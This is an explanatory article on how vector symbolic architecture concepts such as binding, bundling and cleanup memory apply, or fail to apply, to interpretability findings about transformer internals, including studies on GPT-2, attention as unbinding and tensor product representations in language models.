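# Where vector symbolic vocabulary misleads interpretation of neural network internals

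## What the terms mean in engineered vector systems

Vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) are engineered schemes for computing with symbols represented as long vectors, which are ordered lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Their designers combine these vectors using a few fixed operations called binding, unbinding and bundling, and correct noisy results using a stored list called the cleanup memory. Researchers who study the insides of transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, now use the same words for what they find. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026), for instance, describes a transformer's attention mechanism as a soft form of unbinding. In a VSA, "binding" is an operation that a designer specified, with an inverse and a calculable error rate. In work on trained models, it often means only that the model has learned some way to keep track of which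 attribute belongs to which entity. A reader who has the engineering sense in mind may therefore assume that the model has an inverse or a storage limit that nobody has demonstrated.

The engineered systems grew out of an argument in cognitive science. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought needs discrete symbols that combine by rules of syntax, and that the neural network models of the day lacked them. Two years later Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, defined a general way to represent pairs of variables and values as patterns of activity in a network. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, did something similar without making the vectors longer. Gayler (2003), in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, gave the family one of its two common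 names, and Kanerva (2009), in *Hyperdimensional Computing*, gave it the other. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) tabulates twelve members of the family, each with its own kind of vector and its own version of the operations.

### Random vectors and bundles

A VSA designer usually starts by giving each symbol its own random vector. In one common scheme, a coin toss sets each of the D entries to +1 or −1. The designer then compares two vectors, most often by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

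Random vectors are useful here because they are almost always nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. For ±1 vectors, the cosine between two independent draws averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√D, which is 0.01 when D is 10,000. A D-dimensional space has at most D mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with D, as Kleyko and colleagues explain. A designer can therefore add far more symbols than there are dimensions and still keep each one dissimilar to all the others.

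Bundling is addition. The bundle of a, b and c is

s = a + b + c

and some systems then rescale the sum to unit length, or round each entry back to +1 or −1 by majority vote. The bundle stays similar to each of its members, though less so as the members multiply. Plate compares it to a photograph with several exposures, in which a viewer can still recognise each object. VSA authors also call the operation superposition. Interpretability researchers use that word for something else, namely a network that represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal.

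Adding vectors discards information about how they were grouped. Plate's example is a scene with a red circle and a blue triangle. If each object is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, the total for the scene is red + circle + blue + triangle, which is also the total for a scene with a red triangle and a blue circle. Gayler points out that addition also fails with repeated objects, because star + star is 2 × star, a longer copy of the same vector that doesn't represent two separate stars. Vision researchers call a version of the grouping difficulty the binding problem, and VSA designers borrowed both the name and the example from them.

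### Binding and unbinding

Binding keeps pairs of vectors distinct from one another. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) restates Plate's three requirements for it. The bound vector must be dissimilar to both of its inputs. Similar inputs must give similar bound vectors. An inverse operation, unbinding, must recover either input from the bound vector and the other input.

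Several operations meet these requirements to varying degrees. In the table, a and b are the inputs, and c is the bound vector (a matrix C for the outer product). Unbinding is meant to recover a from c and b.

| Binding operation | Formula | Unbinding | Exact for a single pair? | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementwise product | cᵢ = aᵢbᵢ | Multiply c by b again | Yes for ±1 entries, approximately for other real numbers | D |
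| XOR, on vectors of bits | cᵢ = 1 where aᵢ and bᵢ differ, otherwise 0 | XOR c with b again | Yes | D |
| Circular convolution | cⱼ = Σₖ aₖb₍ⱼ₋ₖ₎, indices modulo D | Circular correlation: aⱼ ≈ Σₖ bₖc₍ₖ₊ⱼ₎ | Approximately | D |
| Outer product | Cᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ | Multiply C by b and divide by b·b | Yes | D² |
| Multiplication by a matrix | c = Ma, where the matrix M stands for b | Multiply c by the inverse of M | Yes, if M has an inverse | D, or another size the designer picks |

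The elementwise product of ±1 vectors is the easiest binding operation to follow. Since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, multiplying any such vector by itself gives a vector of ones. Multiplying the product of a and b by b again therefore leaves a. XOR is the same operation written in bits.

Circular convolution mixes all the entries of both inputs into every entry of the result. For vectors of three entries, the first entry of the result is a₀b₀ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁, and the other two follow the same pattern with the indices shifted cyclically. Plate shows why correlation roughly undoes this. When the entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/D, each decoded entry is the original entry multiplied by a factor close to 1, plus noise whose variance is also about 1/D. Signal and noise are therefore about equally strong, so the cosine between the decoded vector and the true one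 is about 0.71, even when the vector stores only one pair. Convolution also has an exact inverse, but Plate preferred correlation because it is less sensitive to noise.

The outer product is Smolensky's operation, and the basis of the tensor product representation (TPR). A TPR treats a structure as a set of fillers, the items in it, each paired with a role, the position the item occupies. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use the sentence *cats chase dogs*, where the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. With fᵢ for the filler vectors and rᵢ for the role vectors, the code for the whole structure is

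T = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

where ⊗ is the outer product. To find the subject, one multiplies T by an unbinding vector u that has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with every other role. All the terms vanish except one, and *cats* comes out with no error at all. Such a u exists whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. That condition also caps the number of roles: a space of 50 dimensions holds at most 50 independent role vectors. Beyond it, unbinding can still be accurate in practice, but the guarantee of exactness is gone.

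The outer product makes a bound representation much larger than its inputs. Two vectors of 1,000 entries bind into a million numbers, and a third level of nesting needs a billion. Most VSAs avoid this growth by compressing the D² products of two D-entry vectors into D numbers. The elementwise product keeps only the diagonal of the outer-product matrix, and circular convolution sums the matrix along its wrapped-around diagonals. The bound vector then has the same form as its inputs, a property called closure, so it can serve as a filler in a larger structure. Kleyko and colleagues leave open whether a TPR, which lacks closure, should count as a VSA or as the ancestor of the family.

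In most VSAs, a bound vector resembles neither of its parts, while a bundle resembles all of them. Gayler writes ∘ for binding and shows that (a + b)·a is greater than zero, while (a ∘ b)·a is zero apart from random fluctuation. One exception is a family that uses vectors of bits, mostly zeros, and binds them by keeping a subset of the ones from each input. The result still resembles both inputs, and users recover the parts by searching for similar vectors, without an unbinding step.

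Two bound vectors can still resemble each other. When a and b are independent, and so are a′ and b′, the similarity of a ∘ b to a′ ∘ b′ is the similarity of a to a′ multiplied by the similarity of b to b′. Replacing one part with an unrelated symbol makes the product zero, so "little star" and "big star" are unrelated vectors even though they share a noun. To make them similar, a designer must add the plain star vector to each.

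Permutation encodes order. The elementwise product, XOR and circular convolution are all commutative, so a ∘ b equals b ∘ a and the result doesn't record which item came first. A permutation ρ reshuffles a vector's entries in a fixed way, such as shifting every entry one place to the right. The result is dissimilar to the original vector, and the reverse permutation recovers the original exactly. A designer can write the sequence x₀, x₁, x₂ as x₀ + ρ(x₁) + ρ(ρ(x₂)), then read the last item by applying the reverse permutation twice and finding the symbol most similar to the result. Some authors count permutation as a second kind of binding, with the position in the sequence as the role.

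### Cleanup memory

Even an exact inverse gives a noisy answer once several pairs are summed into one vector. Unbinding acts on every term in the sum and turns all the pairs except the wanted one into something like random noise, which VSA authors call crosstalk. The systems therefore need a separate cleanup memory, also called item memory, which holds a codebook, a list of every valid vector. Given a noisy vector, it returns the nearest valid one.

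Plate says this component must store every item the system can produce, and must either output the closest item or indicate that nothing stored is close enough. In his own simulations, he kept the vectors in an array and computed every dot product. His estimate of the information involved explains why the stored list is necessary. Suppose a system has 1,024 possible items. Recording three pairs of them takes a little under 60 bits, which a convolution vector of 512 numbers can easily hold. But 60 bits are nowhere near enough to rebuild six vectors of 512 numbers each. The convolution vector contains just enough information to pick the right items from the list, which supplies their full vectors.

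Cleanup also depends on knowing how the vector was built. Kleyko and colleagues note that recovery requires both the codebook and knowledge of which operations the designer applied and in what arrangement. The codebook also determines what counts as noise, because the system can ignore a leftover term only if the codebook does not list it as a valid item.

Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Hey Pentti, We Did It!*, used these parts to build a version of the programming language Lisp in which every expression is a vector. Lisp expressions are built from nested pairs. To encode a pair, they bind the first element to a marker L and the second to a marker R, then add the two products and a tag that marks the result as a pair. To get the first element back, the interpreter unbinds with L and passes the result through the cleanup memory. It repeats this cleanup every time it takes a pair apart,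 so errors do not accumulate across levels of nesting.

### A worked example

Take four random ±1 vectors of 10,000 dimensions, one each for *green*, *blue*, *square* and *circle*, and use the elementwise product for binding. The scene "green square, blue circle" becomes the sum of two products:

s = green ∘ square + blue ∘ circle

Swapping the colours now gives a different vector, blue ∘ square + green ∘ circle, whose similarity to s is close to zero. Plain addition gave both scenes the same vector. The vector s also does not resemble *green* or any of the other three ingredients, so comparing s directly with the vector for *green* would not reveal that the scene contains green.

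To ask what colour the square is, multiply s by *square*:

square ∘ s = green + (square ∘ blue ∘ circle)

In the first term, *square* cancels itself, leaving *green*. The second term is crosstalk, a product of three unrelated random vectors that acts like a new random vector. The answer is the sum of *green* and a random vector of the same length, so its cosine with *green* is about 1/√2, or 0.71.

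In about half of the 10,000 positions, the two products in s have opposite signs and cancel to zero. In the other half they agree, so s is exactly twice *green* ∘ *square*. Multiplying s by *square* therefore recovers twice *green* in the positions where the products agree and leaves zeros in the rest.

The cleanup memory then compares the answer with each vector in the codebook. The answer's similarity to *blue*, *circle*, *square* or any other symbol except *green* is typically about 0.01 in size, positive or negative. Its similarity to *green* is 0.71, about seventy standard deviations above chance. The memory returns the stored vector for *green*, with all 10,000 entries free of noise, and the system can use it in the next step. A question about a shape that is not in the scene, such as *triangle*, would give an answer that resembles nothing in the codebook, which the system could detect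 with a similarity threshold.

With K pairs in the sum, the similarity to the right answer falls to about 1/√K. It is 0.5 for four pairs and 0.1 for a hundred, which is still ten standard deviations above chance. At a thousand pairs it is about 0.03, and in a codebook of several thousand symbols some wrong entry will probably score higher. Longer vectors help by shrinking the chance similarities of the wrong answers, but they don't change the 1/√K. Capacity formulas describe this trade-off. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2026) proves bounds on the number of dimensions that various tasks need for a chosen probability of failure.

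### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer of the network computes something from it and adds the result to it:

new x = x + attention output + MLP output

Layers only add to the residual stream, so at a given position it is the sum of the token's vector and everything the layers have written there so far. This resembles bundling, which is one reason the VSA vocabulary seemed a natural fit.

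Attention is the part that moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, and so produces a query, a key and a value for that position. To compute the output at position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j it can see, which in most language models means position i and the ones before it. It divides these scores by the square root of the key's length, and a function known as softmax turns them into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values:

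oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

If one key matches the query much better than the rest, the output is nearly a copy of the value at that position, but if many keys match about equally well, the output is a blend of their values. Another learned matrix then converts the heads' outputs into the form that the layer adds to the residual stream.

When a model generates text one token at a time, the software stores the keys and values for earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache gains an entry for every new token, whereas a VSA vector has a fixed length however much a designer adds to it.

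The other main part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by another learned matrix. It can use information from other positions only if attention has already added that information to the vector.

Researchers use two main tools to find out what these vectors contain. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal vectors, such as the colour of the square in a description the model has just processed. Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, changes the computation. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, say one with a green square and one with a red square, and copies part of the internal state from the second run into the first. If the model's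 answer changes from green to red, that part of the state affects the answer.

None of these transformer parts has a specification like the one a VSA designer writes in advance. Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly define a VSA by five requirements: a product whose result stays in the same space, an approximate inverse for that product, a rule for choosing the vectors that stand for symbols, a memory of the known symbols, and a measure of similarity. With the capacity results added, the terms mean the following.

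| Term | What the VSA designer specifies | What the user of a VSA can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | A defined operator, the same for every pair of vectors | Closure: the result has the same form as its parts and can enter further bindings (not so for tensor products) |
| Unbinding | An inverse of that operator | Either part returns when the other is known, exactly or with noise of calculable size |
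| Bundling | Addition, with or without rescaling | A capacity formula that links dimensions, number of items and error rate |
| Permutation | A fixed reshuffling of entries | An exact inverse |
| Cleanup memory | A codebook of all valid vectors | The nearest valid vector in place of a noisy one, or a signal that none is near |

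## The view that transformers carry out vector symbolic operations

Some researchers take the VSA vocabulary literally and hold that a trained transformer binds vectors, adds the results into bundles and unbinds them later, using operators it learned in training. Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, looked for these operators in the weights of a small language model. About a year later, Dhayalkar derived them from the formula for attention. The two accounts place binding in different parts of the network, so they differ on what an experimenter should look for.

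### Binding as multiplication by a matrix

For Knittel and colleagues, binding a vector means multiplying it by a suitable matrix. The idea comes from a VSA called MBAT, short for matrix binding of additive terms. Gallant and Okaywe (2015), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, use a small set of matrices, one for each role, and multiply a filler by the matrix for its role. The sentence *researcher saw elephant* becomes

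s = M₁·researcher + M₂·saw + M₃·elephant

where M₁, M₂ and M₃ stand for actor, verb and object. The inverse of M₁ recovers *researcher*, plus crosstalk.

*Orthogonal Matrices for MBAT Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2022) explains that if the matrices are purely random, the entries of M₁ may be much larger than those of M₃. The actor then overwhelms the object, and nesting makes the imbalance worse. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. They also preserve the angles between vectors, and the inverse of each matrix is simply its transpose.

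Knittel and colleagues found that the word embeddings of GPT-2 small, which has a 768-dimensional residual stream, are nearly orthogonal to one another and that its weight matrices are nearly orthogonal too. Matrix binding requires these conditions, but they are weak evidence that the model uses it, because random vectors in 768 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal and networks usually start training from random weights.

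The form of the attention layer is a better argument. Leaving out biases and normalisation, the layer's update at position i is

new xᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ Aₕyₕ

Here yₕ is the weighted average of the residual streams that head h attends to, and Aₕ is the product of that head's value and output matrices. Knittel and colleagues read this as three VSA steps: the head unbinds something from each source position, bundles the results in a weighted average, and binds the bundle again before adding it to the stream. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) had drawn a similar parallel in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describing each matrix as defining a slot where one layer can write data for a later layer to retrieve.

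Consider a head that always attends to the previous token. At the second word of *New York*, the stream after this layer is

x = york + A·new

If A is orthogonal and far from the identity matrix, A·new is nearly perpendicular to the plain vector for *new*, so the model can tell the current word from the one before it. A later layer could recover the earlier word by multiplying by Aᵀ, which gives new + Aᵀ·york. The second term is crosstalk, and the cosine of the result with *new* is about 0.71, as in the green square example.

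Wattenberg and Viégas call the parallel suggestive but inexact. Transformers apply nonlinear functions, including layer normalisation, that matrix binding lacks. The output matrix of a single head has low rank, and the matrices of different heads are not guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal or far from the identity. The measurements on GPT-2 partly address this last concern, but the objection about rank is harder to answer. Each head in GPT-2 small projects 768 dimensions down to 64, so Aₕ discards most of its input and has no inverse on the whole space. A later layer can recover at most the part of the vector that the head kept.

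### Rebuilding neurons from word vectors

Knittel and colleagues also describe the MLP neurons of GPT-2 as testing the stream for bundles. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream x with its input weights w, adds a constant b, and applies a function that passes large positive values and nearly blocks negative ones. If w is a bundle of unit-length word vectors, the dot product roughly counts how many of those words x contains. A neuron with w = monday + tuesday + … + sunday and b = −0.5 would respond to any day of the week. One with w = york + A·new and b = −1.5 would respond only when both parts are present, so it would detect the phrase "New York".

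If transformers carry out vector symbolic operations, a neuron's input weights w should look like a sum of word vectors. Knittel and colleagues tried to rebuild w with a greedy procedure that adds one token embedding at a time, always the one that brings the running sum closest to w, and never revises a choice. The sums are unweighted, so each chosen token counts once. This restriction matters because, with free coefficients, any 768 linearly independent embeddings would reproduce any w exactly, and a perfect fit would not be evidence of vector symbolic operations.

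The rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the real weights for over 80% of neurons in the first layer, and at least 0.3 for 30 to 50% of neurons in the middle layers.

These cosines are hard to judge without knowing how many tokens were summed. The squared cosine is the share of w's squared length that lies along the rebuilt vector, so a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter and 0.3 to 9%. The search also has 50,257 tokens to choose from. If the embeddings behave like random vectors, then even for a random w the best single token has a cosine of about 0.15, the sum of the best five about 0.3, and the sum of the best twenty about 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 would therefore be striking for a sum of three tokens but unremarkable for a sum of fifty.

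The difference between layers is more informative. If the search were flexible enough to fit any vector at 0.5, it would have done so in the middle layers too, but at least half the neurons there did not reach even 0.3. So the first-layer weights probably do have a special relation to sums of word vectors.

That relation has a simpler explanation, however. Gradient descent changes a neuron's input weights by adding multiples of the inputs the neuron received. In the first layer those inputs consist largely of word vectors, so a neuron that learns to respond to a few words will tend to have weights that resemble the sum of those words' vectors, whether or not the network does any binding. The first-layer result therefore supports bundling much more than binding.

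The weaker fit in the middle layers does not necessarily count against the view. By then the stream also holds vectors that attention has multiplied by its matrices, such as A·new, and a neuron that responds to these would not resemble a sum of plain word vectors. But the more of these vectors a researcher includes in the sum, the easier it is to fit any neuron at all, and there could be many of them. Wattenberg and Viégas show that a single binding matrix can double the number of feature vectors in a layer, because every feature v acquires an "echo" Av, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads that could each add echoes.

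Knittel and colleagues state this claim cautiously. They describe a resemblance and operations "similar to VSA". They also say that evidence on whether models like GPT use nearly orthogonal feature vectors was limited when they wrote, and that their principles help explain a significant portion of the weights, which is less than a full account.

### Attention as soft unbinding

Dhayalkar's version starts from the attention formula, oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, and gives each part a VSA counterpart. It doesn't depend on orthogonal weight matrices.

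| Part of the transformer | VSA counterpart | Dhayalkar's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Key kⱼ | Stored role | The key matrix extracts the part a token plays, such as subject or premise |
| Value vⱼ | Filler | The value matrix extracts the content that goes with that role |
| Query qᵢ | Role cue | The query matrix selects the roles that position i looks for |
| Softmax weights αᵢⱼ | Soft unbinding | The head compares the cue with every stored role and returns fillers in proportion to the match |
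| Multiple heads | Parallel binding schemes | Each head has its own query, key and value matrices |
| Residual stream | Bundle | Every layer adds its output to the same vector |
| Position encodings | Permutation | Some encodings rotate vectors by an amount that depends on position, much as a VSA shifts entries |
| MLP | Rewriting of stored items | It re-encodes the contents of the stream nonlinearly |

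Suppose a model reads the program *x = 3, y = 7* and must report the value of x. The query is the cue for x, the keys stand for the two variables, and the values stand for 3 and 7. If the query has a scaled score of 5 with the key for x and is perpendicular to the key for y, y scores 0 and softmax puts over 99% of the weight on 3. The output is almost a clean copy of the right filler.

For this to work, Dhayalkar says, the keys should be nearly orthogonal, attention should be fairly sparse so that one match dominates, and normalisation should keep the geometry consistent. If the two keys in the example have the same length and a cosine of 0.8 with each other, y scores 4 and the weight on 3 falls to 73%, with the other 27% going to 7. Dhayalkar attributes variable confusion, in which a language model mixes up the values of two variables, to this kind of interference between the fillers of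 overlapping roles, or to a later binding overwriting an earlier one. He suspects the encoding of position when a model swaps the roles of premise and conclusion, and interference between bundled items from different contexts when it contradicts itself across related questions.

He also acknowledges an "approximation gap" in real models. Learned keys are not perfectly orthogonal. A single head often does several jobs at once, attention can spread over many tokens, and mixing across layers makes it hard to tell what is bound to what.

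Another difference is that a VSA unbinds a role and a filler that have merged into one vector, while attention keeps the key and the value as two separate vectors, paired only because they come from the same position. Dhayalkar's comparison of the two systems lists attention as both the binding mechanism and the means of unbinding.

For a simpler kind of attention without softmax, the VSA reading is exact. The output is then Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ)vⱼ, which equals Tqᵢ for the matrix

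T = Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ

This is a tensor product representation with the keys as roles and the query as the unbinding vector, so retrieval is exact if the keys are orthonormal and the query equals one of them. Softmax breaks this identity because each weight depends nonlinearly on all the scores. The head therefore needs the individual keys and values, and can't first compress the pairs into a fixed T and query it afterwards. "Soft unbinding" thus differs from exact unbinding in what the model has to store, as well as in precision.

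The same difficulty appears when Dhayalkar extends the mapping to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. He represents each step as an addition of bound pairs to the model's internal state:

new s = s + Σₖ rₖ ⊗ fₖ

with roles such as "subgoal" or "partial result". Nothing in the attention mapping multiplies a role by a filler, however. Softmax multiplies each value by a single number. The ⊗ in the formula would need a counterpart in the network, and Knittel and colleagues' role matrices are one candidate.

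### The proposed measures and the nearest results

*Attention as Binding* is a conceptual synthesis. Dhayalkar proposes three ways to measure "VSA-likeness" and runs none of them.

Three measures could test whether transformers carry out vector symbolic operations. The first is role–filler recoverability. An experimenter would insert known role and filler vectors into a model, through prompts or by editing the residual stream, and check how well a probe recovers the filler when given the role. The second is interference under superposition. The experimenter would combine several bindings, vary their number and similarity, and plot how accuracy declines. The third is alignment with the operators of vector symbolic architectures. The experimenter would fit a known operation, such as circular convolution or a fixed permutation, to what an attention head does to its inputs. The third measure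 would be the most informative, because a model could score well on recoverability by keeping track of pairs in almost any way.

No one seems to have published results for these measures as Dhayalkar defined them. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing recoverability on current models, using Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. Its test sentences vary whether a person acts or is acted upon, and separately whether that person is mentioned first or second, so that word order does not reveal the role. Linear probes, tested on pairs of people left out of their training, identified the role almost perfectly from the residual stream. Probes limited to the "workspace", a small part of the stream that researchers can translate into words, did worse than probes limited to a random subspace of the same size. A VSA user might expect this result because a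 bound vector resembles neither of its parts, but one might also expect it if the model marks roles in some other way that the translation misses. The probes also classify a given person's role, whereas Dhayalkar's test would recover a filler from a role.

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) recover fillers by unbinding in *Hyperdimensional Probe*. They gave six language models unfinished analogies such as *Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to*, and trained a separate network to turn each model's internal state into a VSA vector of 4,096 entries. The training target for this analogy was denmark ∘ krone + mexico ∘ peso, rounded to ±1. Multiplying the network's output by *mexico* should give something close to *peso*, and on average the method retrieved the right concept in 83% of cases. This shows that the models' states contain information about the answer, but not that they hold it in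 bound form. The added network has at least 55 million parameters, and could learn to identify *Mexico* and *peso* separately and then produce the product itself.

Leonhart (2026), in *Sutra*, comes closest to the interference measure, though here too the binding comes from outside the model. Leonhart took embeddings from three text encoders and a protein model, bound them to roles, bundled them and tried to decode each one. With eight pairs in the bundle, random rotations, a form of matrix binding, gave perfect decoding for all four models. The elementwise product gave 87.5% for one text encoder and under 30% for the others. Leonhart attributes the failure to learned embeddings lying in a narrow cone, unlike a VSA's random vectors, so that even unrelated words look similar. If transformers bind at all, this result makes matrix multiplication, the operator Knittel and colleagues chose, more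 plausible than the elementwise product.

Researchers who favour tensor products have come nearest to the third measure. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fitted an explicit binding formula to a model that plays the board game Othello. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derived ordinary linear probes from the unbinding of a tensor product. Both fit a formula to a model's hidden states, whereas Dhayalkar's test would fit one to what an attention head does. A hidden state can have the form of a tensor product even if no head computes one. McCoy and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing the GPT-2 work as a study of processing mechanisms and their own as a study of representations.

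### What the view would explain and what it predicts

If transformers do carry out VSA operations, interpretability researchers could read what fills any role by applying one known inverse, and replace it by subtracting one bound vector and adding another. They could estimate in advance how many facts a residual stream of a given width can hold. They could trace reasoning errors to a cause, such as overlapping roles or an overfull bundle, and change the architecture accordingly. Dhayalkar proposes attention heads that bind by elementwise multiplication, memory layers that store bundles of bound pairs, and training penalties that keep role vectors apart. He expects models with more VSA-like internals to better handle renamed variables and combinations of roles and fillers missing from their training data.

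Three predictions follow from this view. The first is that there should be an operator, a single rule that works for every pair. If a researcher estimates the rule for "subject" from sentences about doctors and lawyers, it should also produce the right vector for a baker as subject. Knittel and colleagues would look for that rule in the weight matrices, while Dhayalkar would look for it in the match between queries and keys.

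Binding should also have an inverse. Given a state that contains several role-filler pairs and the role of one of them, a fixed operation should return the matching filler, even if that filler wasn't used to estimate the operation. Training a separate probe for each role doesn't test this, because each probe may learn a different rule.

Finally, interference should grow with the number of items. In a VSA, the similarity to the right answer falls as 1/√K for K pairs, and similar roles add more interference. Dhayalkar's soft unbinding behaves differently. In the example above, adding 98 more variables that all score 0 lowers the weight on the right value from 99% to 60%. If training makes the scores three times as large, the weight stays above 99.9%. A gradual loss of accuracy as pairs are added would therefore fit both versions. However, a model that answers as reliably about a thousand pairs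 as about ten is unlikely to be retrieving them all from one bundled vector.

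## The view that hidden states are tensor products of roles and fillers

McCoy and colleagues defend a narrower claim than Knittel and colleagues or Dhayalkar do. They hypothesise that ordinary neural networks, which nobody designed to use tensor products, learn hidden states that have the form of a TPR. They do not claim that any part of the network multiplies a role by a filler, and they compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. In symbols, a hidden state h should satisfy

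h ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where the matrix W and the constant vector b are the same for every input.

The matrix W lets the formula match a hidden state of any size. If the filler and role vectors have 20 entries each, their outer product has 400, and W can compress those to the 64 entries of a small network's state. W also allows for a change of coordinates, since a network might hold the same structure in a stretched or rotated form.

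The hypothesis is broader than its name suggests, because the elementwise product and circular convolution are both linear functions of the outer product, so a suitable W turns a TPR into either one. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major VSAs are special cases in this sense. Their method would therefore succeed on a network that used any of them, but it could not tell which. They accept this because they claim only that the network multiplies roles with fillers and adds the results, which all these VSAs do. The difference would matter to a VSA user, however, because some of these codes unbind exactly and others only approximately, and a good fit is compatible with both.

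### How DISCOVER works

McCoy and colleagues illustrate their method, DISCOVER, with a network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder reads the list into a single vector, and a decoder writes the answer from that vector alone. Both are gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one item at a time and update a single state. All ten copies they trained reversed every test list correctly, so the vector must hold the letters and their order. The analysis has four steps.

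1. The researchers choose a role scheme, which is a guess about the kind of position the network keeps track of.
2. They fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b by gradient descent, so that the formula comes as close as possible to the encoder's vectors. The decoder plays no part in the fit.
3. For lists left out of the fit, they compute the formula's vector and give it to the decoder in place of the encoder's.
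4. They count how often the decoder still writes the whole answer correctly.

They compared five role schemes:

| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Result for the reversing network |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Second | Poor |
| Right-to-left | Third from last | Nearly as good as bidirectional |
| Bidirectional | Second, and third from last | At least 99.98% correct in all ten copies |
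| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | Worse than bidirectional |
| Bag of words | Present | Poor |

The failures of other role schemes suggest that the bidirectional result is not simply due to a flexible formula. Left-to-right roles are a good way to write down a list and have as many adjustable parameters as right-to-left roles, yet they did not fit. The neighbour scheme has 729 possible roles, against 21 for the bidirectional one, and still did worse.

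A role scheme that fits well may still include information the network doesn't use. If a network encoded only left-to-right positions, bidirectional roles would still fit it perfectly, because the fit could ignore the right-to-left position in each role. DISCOVER can show that some TPR is sufficient, but it doesn't identify the simplest one.

### Small networks

McCoy and colleagues repeated the analysis with four architectures and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. A standard transformer is an easy case because its encoder produces one vector per letter, and each vector may need to hold only that letter and its position. They therefore also built a bottleneck transformer whose decoder receives only the first vector, which must then hold the whole list. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 99% for every combination of architecture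 and task except the bottleneck transformer on reversal, where it was 97.3%.

They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which makes the letters' original order irrelevant. The bag-of-words scheme, which records no order, now fitted reasonably well. This suggests that the method does not find ordered structure in every network. But even the best scheme reached only 93.5% for the sorting GRU and 87.1% for the transformer. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks may follow a TPR only roughly, or that they may use roles nobody tried. The second explanation could be given for any imperfect fit, which makes the general hypothesis hard to refute.

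### Sentences stored at the full stop

Language models hold a separate vector for each token at each layer, whereas DISCOVER requires one vector for a whole structure. McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, the first position where a model has access to the entire sentence. They examined five layers in each of seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. For each layer, they first trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding text, word for word, from the full stop's vector. The reconstructions were always correct for simple sentences such as *The spy helped the poet*. They were typically over 85% correct for lists of three to five nouns, and over 50% for sentences with more varied syntax.

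They then gave vectors from a fitted TPR to the same reconstruction model. It again reconstructed simple sentences perfectly, and it reconstructed lists about as well as it had from the real vectors. It often reconstructed complex sentences much more accurately from the fitted vectors than from the real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, accuracy on these sentences rose from 71% to 96%.

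McCoy and colleagues conclude that the language model's vectors have noisy TPR structure, which the formula reproduces without the noise. They connect this with an old dispute over whether neural networks replace symbols or merely implement them, and take a middle position called limitivism, the view that networks approximate symbol systems without ever quite being them. The gain is limited as evidence, though, because the formula computes its vector from the sentence itself and so supplies every word in the right role even where the model's own vector has lost it. The 96% shows that the reconstruction model relies on TPR-like structure, but not that the full stop's vector holds that much of the sentence.

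In the complex sentences, roles based on bidirectional word position fitted substantially better than syntactic roles, even with a reconstruction model retrained to output parse trees. In the simple sentences, the subject is always the second word, so good results with "subject" and "object" roles could equally reflect word order.

### GPT-OSS in four domains

The full-stop experiments used a newly trained model to read the vectors, so they don't show that the language model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues addressed this by giving GPT-OSS six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. The model evaluated expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, drew conclusions from syllogisms and predicted the output of short Python programs. It also rewrote sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions.

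This time the formula replaced the model's vectors at all 25 layers for every token in the part of the prompt that varied between examples. GPT-OSS then generated its answer by attending to the replacements. The experiment took just over 3,000 hours of computing on high-end GPUs.

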